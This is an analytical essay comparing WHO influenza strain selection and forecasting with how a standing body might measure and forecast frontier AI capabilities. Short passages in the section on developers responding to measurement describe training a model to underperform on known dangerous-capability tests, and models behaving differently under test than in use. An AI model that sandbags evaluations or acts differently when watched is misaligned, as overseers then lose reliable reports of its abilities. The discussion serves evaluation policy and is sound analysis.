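Antigenic distance matters because it affects who falls ill, and researchers have measured that link directly. In a 1972 trial, Hobson and colleagues deliberately exposed volunteers to live influenza virus. *Evaluation of Antihemagglutinin and Antineuraminidase Antibodies as Correlates of Protection* reports that antibody titres of 18 to 36 before exposure were associated with 50% protection from infection. American and European regulators have since defined a titre of at least 40 as protective.

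In fact there is no sharp threshold. Coudeville, Bailleux and colleagues (2010), in *Relationship between haemagglutination-inhibiting antibody titres and clinical protection against influenza*, pooled 15 studies of nearly 5,900 adults, 1,304 of whom caught influenza. (Four of the six authors worked, or had worked, for the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi Pasteur.) Protection rose gradually with the titre T, along an S-shaped curve:

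protection = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln T − α)))

Here α determines the titre that gives 50% protection, and β determines how steeply protection rises with titre. The pooled estimates, α = 2.84 and β = 1.30, imply 50% protection at a titre of about 17, about 75% at 40, and 94% at 150.

The curve shows why the same antigenic distance can greatly reduce one person's protection and barely change another's. If someone with a titre of 160 against the vaccine virus meets a virus three units away, their effective titre is 20 and their protection falls from about 95% to 55%. Someone who started at 1280 drops to 160 and loses only about five percentage points. Both calculations assume that human antibodies weaken as much as the ferret's do. They also apply only to adults. *Immunogenicity of AS03-adjuvanted and non-adjuvanted trivalent inactivated influenza vaccines in elderly adults* cites a finding that children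 under six needed a titre of 110 for 50% protection against H3N2.

Most people, unlike laboratory ferrets, have already been exposed to several influenza viruses, which affects the antibodies they make, so WHO's laboratories also test human serum. For the February 2026 meeting they used 15 serum panels from vaccinated children, adults and older adults. The human and ferret results sometimes differed. Ferret antibodies against the H1N1 viruses in the existing vaccine recognised recent viruses well, but antibodies from vaccinated people were significantly weaker against some of them.

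### Defects of the assay

The HI assay works only if the virus clumps red blood cells, and H3N2 has become worse at this. According to *Evaluation of Vaccine Immunogenicity*, H3N2 viruses began to lose the ability to clump chicken cells in the late 1990s, and more laboratories now use guinea pig cells instead. *Insights into the antigenic advancement of influenza A(H3N2) viruses, 2011–2018* (Jorquera, Mishin and colleagues, 2019) reported that HI could not characterise a large proportion of circulating H3N2 viruses. Laboratories now supplement HI with neutralisation tests, which show whether serum stops the virus from infecting living cells.

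When Jorquera and colleagues ran their own neutralisation test 15 times, the titres varied a good deal, but the ratios between titres varied much less. Whatever makes the test stronger or weaker on a given day affects both titres and largely cancels out in the ratio. This is a good reason to measure distance from a reference virus rather than rely on absolute titres.

Eggs cause a different problem, as they did for the B/Victoria strain of February 2026. Mutations that help a human virus grow in eggs can alter HA where antibodies bind. The H3N2 strain in egg-based vaccines for 2016–17 lost a sugar attachment site that most circulating viruses had, as *Subtype H3N2 Influenza A Viruses* explains. As a result, serum from people who received egg-grown vaccine inhibited egg-grown H3N2 viruses well and cell-grown ones poorly, according to *Enhanced isolation of influenza viruses in qualified cells*.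 The egg-adapted HA of the 2019–20 H3N2 strain differed from the wild version by only three amino acids, but *Antigenic assessment of the H3N2 component* reports that ferrets infected with the egg-adapted virus made antibodies that neutralised the wild one only moderately well. Such changes do not always matter. *Glycan site loss in two egg-adapted live attenuated influenza vaccine strains* (Hirst, Napier and colleagues, 2025) reports no mismatch in two live vaccine strains that had each lost a sugar site. The researchers all worked for AstraZeneca, which makes a live vaccine.

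HA tests also miss some kinds of immunity. Antibodies against neuraminidase, the virus's other main surface protein, make illness less severe, T cells destroy infected cells, and antibodies in the airways can stop a virus before it spreads further. Parvez, Pathrathota and colleagues (2025) review all three in *Influenza Virus*. These kinds of immunity may partly explain why people are sometimes well protected against strains to which they have low HI titres, as Wikramaratna and Rambaut (2015) note in *Relationship between haemagglutination inhibition titre and immunity to influenza in ferrets*.

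*The challenges of vaccine strain selection* (Perofsky and Nelson, 2020) describes the antibody tests as laborious, hard to interpret and inconsistent between laboratories, but still more useful for forecasting than gene sequences alone. The second premise is therefore true enough of influenza. The viruses that experts are trying to match keep changing, but the experts still measure the same protein, with the same basic assay and the same unit of distance.

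### AI evaluations beside the assay

An AI capability evaluation also compares something new with something familiar. The table sets its parts beside those of the influenza system.

| | Influenza | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Viruses from patients | Existing models, attempting tasks that evaluators have written |
| Who tests it | Public laboratories that share reference materials | Developers, and outside testers to whom they give access |
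| Unit | Twofold dilutions of serum | Usually the percentage of tasks solved, on a different scale for each test |
| Link to harm | Infection rates at known antibody levels | Mostly expert judgement, with a few trials on volunteers |

AI test scores have no common unit. A rise from 40% to 60% may be a great advance on one test and a small one on another. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish them, and evaluators have to write a harder one with a new scale. The HI assay also has a limit, because it cannot measure very distant viruses, but laboratories can make antiserum against a newer virus and keep the same unit.

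WHO also distributes a kit of reagents to influenza laboratories every year, and Ampofo and colleagues describe how the centres use common reference reagents to compare their results. An AI network could similarly use a reference model, with each institute running the same downloadable weights through its tests alongside the new model. If the reference model did unusually well at one institute, that institute's test conditions would be the likely cause. This would make results on the same test easier to compare across institutes, though different tests could still measure different things.

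### Why one model has many scores

An AI model's score depends on the test conditions, such as the tools it can use. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave language models an interface for searching files, editing code and running tests, and had them fix real software faults. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 12.5% of the problems this way, whereas the same model, with the same weights, had solved only 1.3% when it received some relevant files and had to write the fix without such tools.

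Prompting matters too, though usually less. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) raised GPT-4's score on a set of medical exam questions from about 82% to 90%. They chose better worked examples for the prompt, asked the model to reason step by step and combined several of its answers.

Evaluators can also let a model use more computation at run time, either by thinking for longer or by trying again. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found that one model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each and only one had to be correct. Repeated attempts are most useful where answers can be checked automatically. This is often true of hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked.

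Finally, someone can train the model further. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys improvements that people make after the main training run, including better tools, better prompts and additional training. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

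HI results also depend on test conditions, but laboratories can fix the dose of virus and the concentration of cells because these affect only the measurement. In an AI test, the tools and computation available also affect how much harm the model could do, and a criminal can build better tools or buy more computation. A score is therefore best read as a minimum, since a more skilled or better-funded person might get the model to do more. A requirement that applies above a certain score should specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget for the test. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold by putting little effort into testing its model. A model may also behave differently under test than in use.

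### A model that does not exist yet

WHO's experts can examine the viruses they are choosing between. On Smith and colleagues' antigenic map, viruses from a new cluster sometimes appear up to two years before that cluster becomes dominant. So next season's main virus is often already in a laboratory freezer when the experts meet, even if they don't know which one it is.

A body that met before a frontier model's training began would have no such sample. It could test only related models, such as the predecessor, which may lack the ability that would make the new model dangerous. Instead of testing, some laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, but computation predicts any particular ability even less well than tests of related models do.

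Influenza experts need to forecast only which existing variant will spread, whereas an AI body would have to forecast what a new model will be able to do and then what people will do with it. This difference weakens the analogy more than the lack of a common unit does, because better evaluations would not remove it.

### Developers can respond to the measurement

Unlike influenza viruses, which cannot plan around WHO's recommendation, AI developers can read a rule before they decide what to build, what to test and which results to publish.

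AI developers already respond to measurements that affect their reputation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to get a score that overstates how good its model is. Under a safety rule, a developer would instead want a low score on dangerous abilities, and it would have similar means of getting one. It might train the model to do badly on the known test questions without removing the underlying ability.

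It also helps that a requirement to filter training data would change the hazard itself, whereas a vaccine recommendation cannot remove a mutation from a virus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models learned much less about the subject, even after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of related material, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering was not enough by itself. A filtering requirement would have to be in place before training, which makes it one of the better candidates for an advance decision.

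### Common scales for AI

Researchers have started to build common scales of AI capability, which is the best reply to the complaint about units. Two of the best known are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

The method behind the ECI resembles an antigenic map. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They start with an incomplete table of models and benchmarks, since nobody has run every model on every test. They assume that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected score is then:

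score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can include both an old model that failed every hard test and a new one that passes every easy test. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

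The ECI is a single number, so it doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by subject. Two models with equal scores may differ greatly in how much they know about viruses. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, mostly mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. It combines results obtained with different tools and budgets, so it has some of the problems described above.

METR's scale has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. They timed people with relevant skills on the tasks, tested AI models on them too, and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate fell with task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7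 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

A success rate of 50% is too low for most uses, and the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long. The tasks were also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. The human times depend on who does the task. In one comparison, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. The scale also has an upper limit, which is a similar problem to a titre of "below 40". In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could already do nearly all the tasks.

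Scores on both scales have risen quickly, and both are useful for following general progress, but a higher score only predicts success on more tasks. The curve that Coudeville and colleagues fitted has nearly the same mathematical form as the ECI's, but it predicts illness. No equivalent curve relates an ECI score or a time horizon to the probability or severity of harm.

### Dangerous abilities as targets

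WHO's laboratories test whether antibodies from the current vaccine still work, not how dangerous influenza is overall. A standing AI body could similarly test whether models have passed a particular level in a few dangerous fields, and may not need to measure capability in general.

Hacking is the most promising of these. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. Steps are an easy unit to understand, and each is something a real attacker would do. The result still depended on the token limit, and raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The network also had no defenders, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected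 company. The test soon became less useful for measuring further progress. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

AI capability is harder to measure in biology, because a person has to turn the model's advice into laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. This suggests that such a model could greatly help a beginner.

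*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that did not find that help. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. This shows that a model with a high score on a written test may not give practical help. The trial does not rule out harm from current models, though, because the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and much stronger models have appeared since.

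Such trials are the closest AI equivalent to Hobson's experiment with volunteers. They are slow and expensive, and the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear. Influenza researchers can still use a curve based on studies from the 1940s onwards because the relation between antibodies and protection has been fairly stable, but the relation between an AI test score and harm changes as people learn to use the models and as defences improve.

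Loss of control is even harder to measure, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The second premise therefore holds reasonably well for hacking, less well for biology and poorly for loss of control. A body that wanted measurable targets could start with hacking, provided it fixed the test conditions, ran a reference model each time and replaced the test before the best models could complete it.

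## How forecast accuracy falls with distance

Laboratories can measure only the viruses that exist today, but the vaccine has to work next winter. The third premise is that experts can forecast the hazard over the lead time well enough to beat a simple rule, such as keeping last year's choice. Influenza researchers have tested their forecasts on almost fifteen years of data, while AI forecasters have a few trend lines and a short record of predictions checked against outcomes.

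### A race between known clades

Many influenza forecasts build on a model that Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published in 2014. It treats the coming year as a race between clades that already exist. Each clade has a present share of infections, x, and a fitness, f, which is its growth rate relative to the others. To forecast the shares after a time t, the model multiplies each present share by an exponential growth factor, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Dengue genetic divergence generates within-serotype antigenic variation, but serotypes dominate evolutionary dynamics*, which applies a similar model to another virus, gives the formula in this form:

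future share of clade i = x_i e^(f_i t) / (sum of x_j e^(f_j t) over all clades j)

Suppose that clade A causes 80% of infections and clade B 20%, and that B's fitness is higher by 2 per year. Only the difference matters, so A's fitness can be set to zero:

B's share after one year = 0.2e² / (0.8 + 0.2e²) = 1.48 / 2.28 = 65%

A vaccine against today's commonest clade would therefore miss most of next year's infections. After three months, though, B would have only 29%.

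The same example shows why forecasts become less accurate further ahead. Suppose the true difference in fitness could be anything from 1 to 3. After three months, B's share would be between 24% and 35%, and A would still be the more common clade. After a year, the same uncertainty about fitness would have compounded for four times as long, so B's share could be anywhere from 40% to 83%, and nobody could say which clade the vaccine should match.

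Researchers can't observe fitness directly, so they infer it from the viruses' genes. Łuksza and Lässig scored a clade higher for changes at the sites where antibodies bind and lower for changes elsewhere, since most of those are slightly harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, their method correctly predicted growth for 93% of the clades that grew and decline for 76% of those that declined. A later method, the local branching index, measures how quickly each part of the viruses' family tree has been branching. A successful clade's fitness falls as the people who catch it become immune, so the dengue researchers recalculated fitness every three months in their longer forecasts.

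These methods may be worse at forecasting than their scores suggest. *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* followed individual mutations through 19 years of H3N2 evolution. On average, a mutation that was becoming more common kept doing so for no more than a few months, though H1N1 was more predictable. The paper attributes the branching index's success to picking viruses that resemble the future population, even though the index cannot predict which mutations will keep spreading. That is somewhat reassuring for WHO, because a vaccine strain needs to resemble the viruses that will circulate.

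Predictions of which virus clusters will become dominant also depend on good growth estimates. In *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2*, when the best models had the true growth rates, 81% of the clusters they predicted would become dominant did so. When the models had only approximate rates, 67% did.

### Twelve months against three

*Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) provides the most careful measurement of how accuracy falls with distance. The study used H3N2 sequences collected between April 2005 and October 2019, 90 a month, spread evenly over ten regions of the world. It forecast each clade's share 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, using only the sequences that would have been available on the day of each forecast.

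That last condition matters because laboratories take time to publish sequences. In 2019, H3N2 sequences reached the main public database an average of 98 days after the swab was taken. Huddleston and Bedford therefore ran every forecast with a realistic delay of about three months, a one-month delay like the one laboratories achieved for COVID-19, and no delay. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for clades that had at least a 10% share when the forecast was made.

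| Months ahead | No delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay | Largest single miss (three-month delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 75 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 79 |
| 12 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 78 |

With realistic delays, the average error at 12 months was twice the error at three months. Huddleston and Bedford write in their abstract that a six-month horizon cut errors "to 25%" of the 12-month average, which would be about five points. Their table and discussion show that it cut errors by 25%, from 20 points to 15.

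The median error was 12 points at six, nine and twelve months, so a typical forecast was no worse at a year than at half a year. But the bad misses grew larger, and they matter more than the average to anyone choosing a vaccine. A miss of 78 points could mean expecting a clade to cause 85% of infections and finding that it causes 7%. Huddleston and Bedford recommend giving WHO's experts a range with each forecast, which seems a reasonable minimum.

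Small clades were particularly hard to forecast. Three-quarters of all the clades had a share below 10%, and the forecasts too often missed the ones that would grow rapidly, which are the clades WHO most needs to know about.

Cutting the sequencing delay from three months to one, with no other change, made the 12-month forecasts slightly worse on average and improved them at only about a third of the dates. Huddleston and Bedford suspect that the branching index already overrates large clades and that extra sequences make it overrate them more. When they replaced the index with the best fitness values available in hindsight, faster sequencing did help, though only about a quarter as much as choosing strains six months later. The shorter delay helped more with three-month forecasts, reducing the average error from 10 points to 8 and the largest from 50 to 36. Faster sequencing also gives laboratories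 more time to prepare candidate viruses, a benefit this test could not measure.

### Comparison with doing nothing

The premise requires only that experts do better than a simple rule, so an error of 20 points does not by itself refute it. *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison with simulated viruses, whose true fitness is known. It measures how many amino acids separate the forecast population from the one that existed a year later. Assuming no change gave an average distance of 9.0. A forecast from true fitness gave 6.8 and beat the no-change rule at 32 of 33 dates. The best possible forecast using only viruses that existed at the start would still have been 4.6 away, because new mutations appear during the year and no model of this kind can include them.

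About half of a year's evolution was therefore impossible to forecast from the start, and even a forecast made with perfect knowledge of fitness captured only about half of the rest. Forecasting was reliably but only modestly better than doing nothing.

Perofsky and Nelson report that, with real viruses, two of the models in the 2020 study forecast H3N2 better than WHO's selections did. However, forecasts from gene sequences alone had gone wrong in recent years, when several clades circulated together and a dominant one suddenly declined in 2019. WHO's H3N2 strain had failed to match the circulating viruses in six of fifteen seasons. It would probably have failed more often if the experts had not updated it, since H3N2 usually drifts far enough in two years to justify a new strain. WHO can often keep a strain for one more year, but could rarely keep it for three.

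Newer models promise better forecasts. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* describes one, beth-1, that follows the spread of each mutation separately instead of each clade. On 17 past H3N2 seasons, its chosen strains differed from the circulating viruses by an average of 7.5 amino acids in HA, against 11.7 for WHO's. The team also tested beth-1 in advance, as few others have done, by sending its predictions to WHO before the northern meetings for three seasons, from 2020–21 to 2022–23. Its strains matched the antibody-binding sites at least as well as WHO's each time, and for H3N2 in 2021–22 they matched much better (4.2 differences against 10.8).

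This is good evidence, but it covers only three seasons, and genetic differences are an unreliable guide to antigenic ones. WHO also had to recommend viruses that factories could grow, a constraint that did not apply to beth-1. Some of the team work at Beth Bioinformatics, a company that shares the model's name.

Agarwal, Yogarayan and Sayeed (2026), in *FluEvoFormer*, describe their machine-learning model as prospective, but they tested it on seasons that were already over. For each season, the model used only data available before 1 February to choose a strain for the following winter. Its choice scored better than WHO's in nine of ten H3N2 seasons and seven of ten H1N1 seasons. The score combines laboratory measurements of antigenic match with the viruses' shares of the season, so it doesn't directly measure how many people would have fallen ill. The data cutoff is a fair precaution, but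 it cannot stop researchers from choosing, among many possible designs, one that happens to suit seasons whose outcomes they know.

For influenza the third premise is true, then, but only just comfortable at the distance that WHO has to work with.

### Extrapolating AI capability

The growth rate of METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by task length, is the nearest thing in AI to a fitness estimate. METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. Recent growth has been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported that by October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

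A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The next table compares the long-run rate with the recent one.

| Time ahead | Growth if doubling takes 210 days | Growth if doubling takes 129 days | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 4.4 times | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 7.1 times | 2.1 |
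| 3 years | 37 times | 360 times | 10 |

Over three months, the choice of trend hardly changes the forecast. Over nine months, the two forecasts differ by nearly a factor of two, and over the three years it takes to write a technical standard, by a factor of ten.

The rate may have changed again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task lengths sped up in the same proportion, which is only an assumption, task lengths would double about every 65 days and grow 19-fold in nine months. Outsiders cannot check much of this because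 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A forecast also depends on its starting point, which is less certain than the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the recent rate.

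Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on the usual chart may be straight partly by luck.

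Every trend like this must eventually slow or end, but the data don't show when. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the data would therefore produce very different ceilings. That is a sensible statistical choice, but it means the forecast contains no information about a slowdown.

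### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

A body relying on the seven-month trend that METR published in March 2025 would have underestimated later models. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes that February, the trend implied about 87 minutes by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. It implied just under three hours by February 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. (METR first reported 14.5 hours and lowered the figure after correcting a mistake in its analysis.) The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6 after six months and by a factor of more than 4 after a year. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, and the 12-hour figure is very imprecise, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the forecast.

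People who tried to allow for acceleration did not necessarily do better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to establish how far off she was.

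Some forecasts for 2025 erred the other way, predicting more progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen fairly persuasive arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August of that year, about three and a half times what GPT-5 managed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, had models solving 85% of a well-known set of software problems by the end of the same month, but a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the best score was about 75%.

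By November 2026 informed people disagreed about whether the forecasts had been too high or too low. Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster. Nine days later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of models. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he found that extrapolating METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The *AI 2027* forecasts gave lengths more than 110 times those in either company's data.

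These views conflict less than they seem to, because work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to include more of this messier work. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the exponential trend continued where success is easy to check, while models lagged on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. For a safety body, the trend is therefore probably a better guide to hacking, where a break-in either works or doesn't, than to abilities that depend on judgement.

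This record is thin. People tend to write up the forecasts that surprised them. Huddleston and Bedford applied one method for forecasting influenza at every past date and every distance and published all the errors, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI. A standing body could do it on a small budget, and should before it relies on any forecast.

### Which AI question resembles the influenza one

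"Forecasting AI risk" can mean predicting how fast a known ability will improve, which dangerous ability will appear next, or whether a new kind of hazard will arise. Influenza models make only something like the first kind of prediction, because they multiply each clade's present share by a growth factor. A clade that nobody has collected has a present share of zero, so its predicted share is also zero.

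The growth of an ability that evaluators already measure is reasonably comparable to the growth of a clade that laboratories have already sampled. Once Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes completed the simulated network attack, forecasters could reasonably ask how soon models would succeed nearly every time and how soon a downloadable model would do the same. As with small clades, though, they will have little evidence about whether an ability that appears in one attempt out of fifty is about to grow quickly. They would also need recent results, which matter most for short forecasts, but METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not evaluate every important one.

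The general trend is much less useful for predicting which dangerous ability comes next. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. At a doubling time of 129 days, a tenfold difference between two fields corresponds to a lag of about 14 months. So a body might know the overall rate of progress precisely and still misjudge by more than a year when models could guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work, for example. It would need separate measurements for each dangerous field, and in biology each measurement may require a slow trial with volunteers.

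Forecasters have no series of past data for a new kind of AI hazard. The problem is milder for influenza, because the coming year's new mutations nearly always arise in descendants of viruses that laboratories already hold. A vaccine against the parent virus usually gives some protection against its descendants. There is no general reason to expect a safeguard against one AI hazard to work against an unrelated one.

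The third premise therefore holds for AI only in part, for abilities with an established metric and over perhaps three to six months. The safety measures that most need an early decision, such as weight security and technical standards, take years. The proposal can still work for some of them, because they don't require a body to forecast as precisely as WHO does. If WHO's experts choose the wrong clade, factories make the wrong vaccine, but a body that misjudges how fast a known ability is growing may still require the right safety measure, with the wrong deadline. For example, if weights need protection against state attackers once task lengths have grown eightfold, that would happen in about 13 months at the recent rate and 21 months at the older one, and the same secure data centre is needed either way. Accuracy matters much more when the body has to choose between measures, such as safeguards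 for biology and safeguards for hacking, because it must then know which danger will come first.

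## Commit now or wait: the decision worked through

Forecasts improve as the season gets closer, but the time left for making vaccine shrinks. The fourth premise, that committing early gives better results than waiting for more evidence, depends on which of these effects is larger. Operations researchers have analyzed this trade-off for influenza in some detail, and WHO has twice delayed choosing a strain so that it could see more data.

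### A choice with a deadline

*Repeated Commit-or-Defer Decisions with a Deadline* (Kornish and Keeney, 2008) models strain selection as a series of dates. On each date, the committee either commits to a strain, which ends the process, or defers and gathers more information. The vaccine has to be ready by autumn, so each deferral leaves less time to make it. The committee must therefore weigh the value of more information against the doses that factories could have made in the meantime. Makers of fashion goods have the same problem because they must have their stock ready for the season.

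The committee can solve this kind of problem by working backwards from the deadline. On the last possible date, it has to pick whichever strain looks better. One period earlier, it compares the result of committing now with the average result of waiting one more period and then choosing well. Repeating this comparison for each earlier date gives a rule for when to stop waiting.

INFORMS, which published the study, reported Kornish's two practical conclusions in *New Decision Model Seeks to Avert Flu Vaccine Mismatch of 2007-2008 Season* (2008). Kornish concluded that the FDA should be willing to defer its choice when the early evidence is inconclusive, even if that means not enough vaccine for everyone, and that it should reconsider the fixed structure of one strain per type. If the experts agree on two strains but are split over the third, the vaccine could contain four.

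Deferral makes sense only if the extra time is likely to bring useful evidence. It is also awkward for officials, because if nothing new turns up and they choose the strain they would have chosen anyway, everyone can see that they gave up production time for nothing.

Cho (2010), in *The Optimal Composition of Influenza Vaccines Subject to Random Production Yields*, added uncertainty about how well a new strain will grow. Cho used an average yield of 0.9 doses per egg, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for strains already in the vaccine and 0.4 for new ones, according to Özaltın's (2011) doctoral dissertation, *Optimal Design of the Annual Influenza Vaccine*.

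This uncertainty favours the old strain even if both yield the same on average, because vaccine left over at the end of a season is worthless. Suppose that 100 million people want the vaccine. Factories can certainly make 100 million doses with the old strain, while the new one will give either 60 million or 140 million, with equal chances. On average, people can then use 100 million doses of the old strain but only 80 million of the new one. If a matched vaccine is 50% effective and a mismatched one 20%, the committee should switch only if the new strain has more than a 63% chance of dominating. Without the uncertainty about yield, 50% would be enough.

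### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and ignores differences in yield. Strain A will dominate next winter with probability 0.6 and strain B with probability 0.4. The vaccine's effectiveness is 0.5 if it matches the dominant strain and 0.2 if it doesn't. Factories will make 100 million doses if the committee commits now and 85 million if it waits a month. Multiplying doses by effectiveness gives a rough count of the people protected.

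Committing to A now gives:

100 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 38 million people protected

If a month's wait would reveal the dominant strain with certainty, waiting gives:

85 × 0.5 = 42.5 million

Perfect information is therefore worth having, despite the lost doses. Real evidence is less reliable. If it points to the right strain a fraction q of the time, waiting gives:

85 × (0.5q + 0.2(1 − q)) = 85 × (0.2 + 0.3q) million

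This exceeds 38 million only if q is above about 0.82. The committee already has a 60% chance of being right, so a month of surveillance would have to remove more than half of its remaining risk of error. If the month's evidence pointed to the right strain only 70% of the time, waiting would protect about 3 million fewer people than committing now.

The result is sensitive to how many doses the delay costs.

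| Doses available after waiting | Accuracy needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|
| 100 million | More than 60% |
| 95 million | More than 67% |
| 90 million | More than 74% |
| 85 million | More than 82% |
| 80 million | More than 92% |
| 76 million or fewer | Even certainty is not enough |

A loss of 15% is about right for a four-week wait if candidate viruses for both strains are ready, since four weeks is 16% of the usual 25. Rockman and Laurie allow 15 to 17 weeks when no candidate is ready. In that time factories would make only 60 to 68 million doses, assuming that output is proportional to time, and waiting would not be worthwhile whatever the committee learned. Waiting is therefore a reasonable option only if candidates for both strains are prepared in advance, even though some may never be needed.

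If the committee already thinks A has more than a 75% chance of dominating, committing now is better than waiting, even if waiting would provide perfect information. This agrees with Kornish's advice to defer only when the early evidence is inconclusive.

Factories with just enough capacity for 100 million doses of a three-strain vaccine could instead include both strains and make 75 million four-strain doses. Those doses would match either A or B and protect 37.5 million people, almost as many as committing to A. With a little spare capacity, including both would be the better choice. This option has become more practical since B/Yamagata disappeared, because manufacturers who used to make four-strain vaccines now make three-strain ones. Rockman and Laurie mention a second strain of the same subtype as one possible use of the free fourth place.

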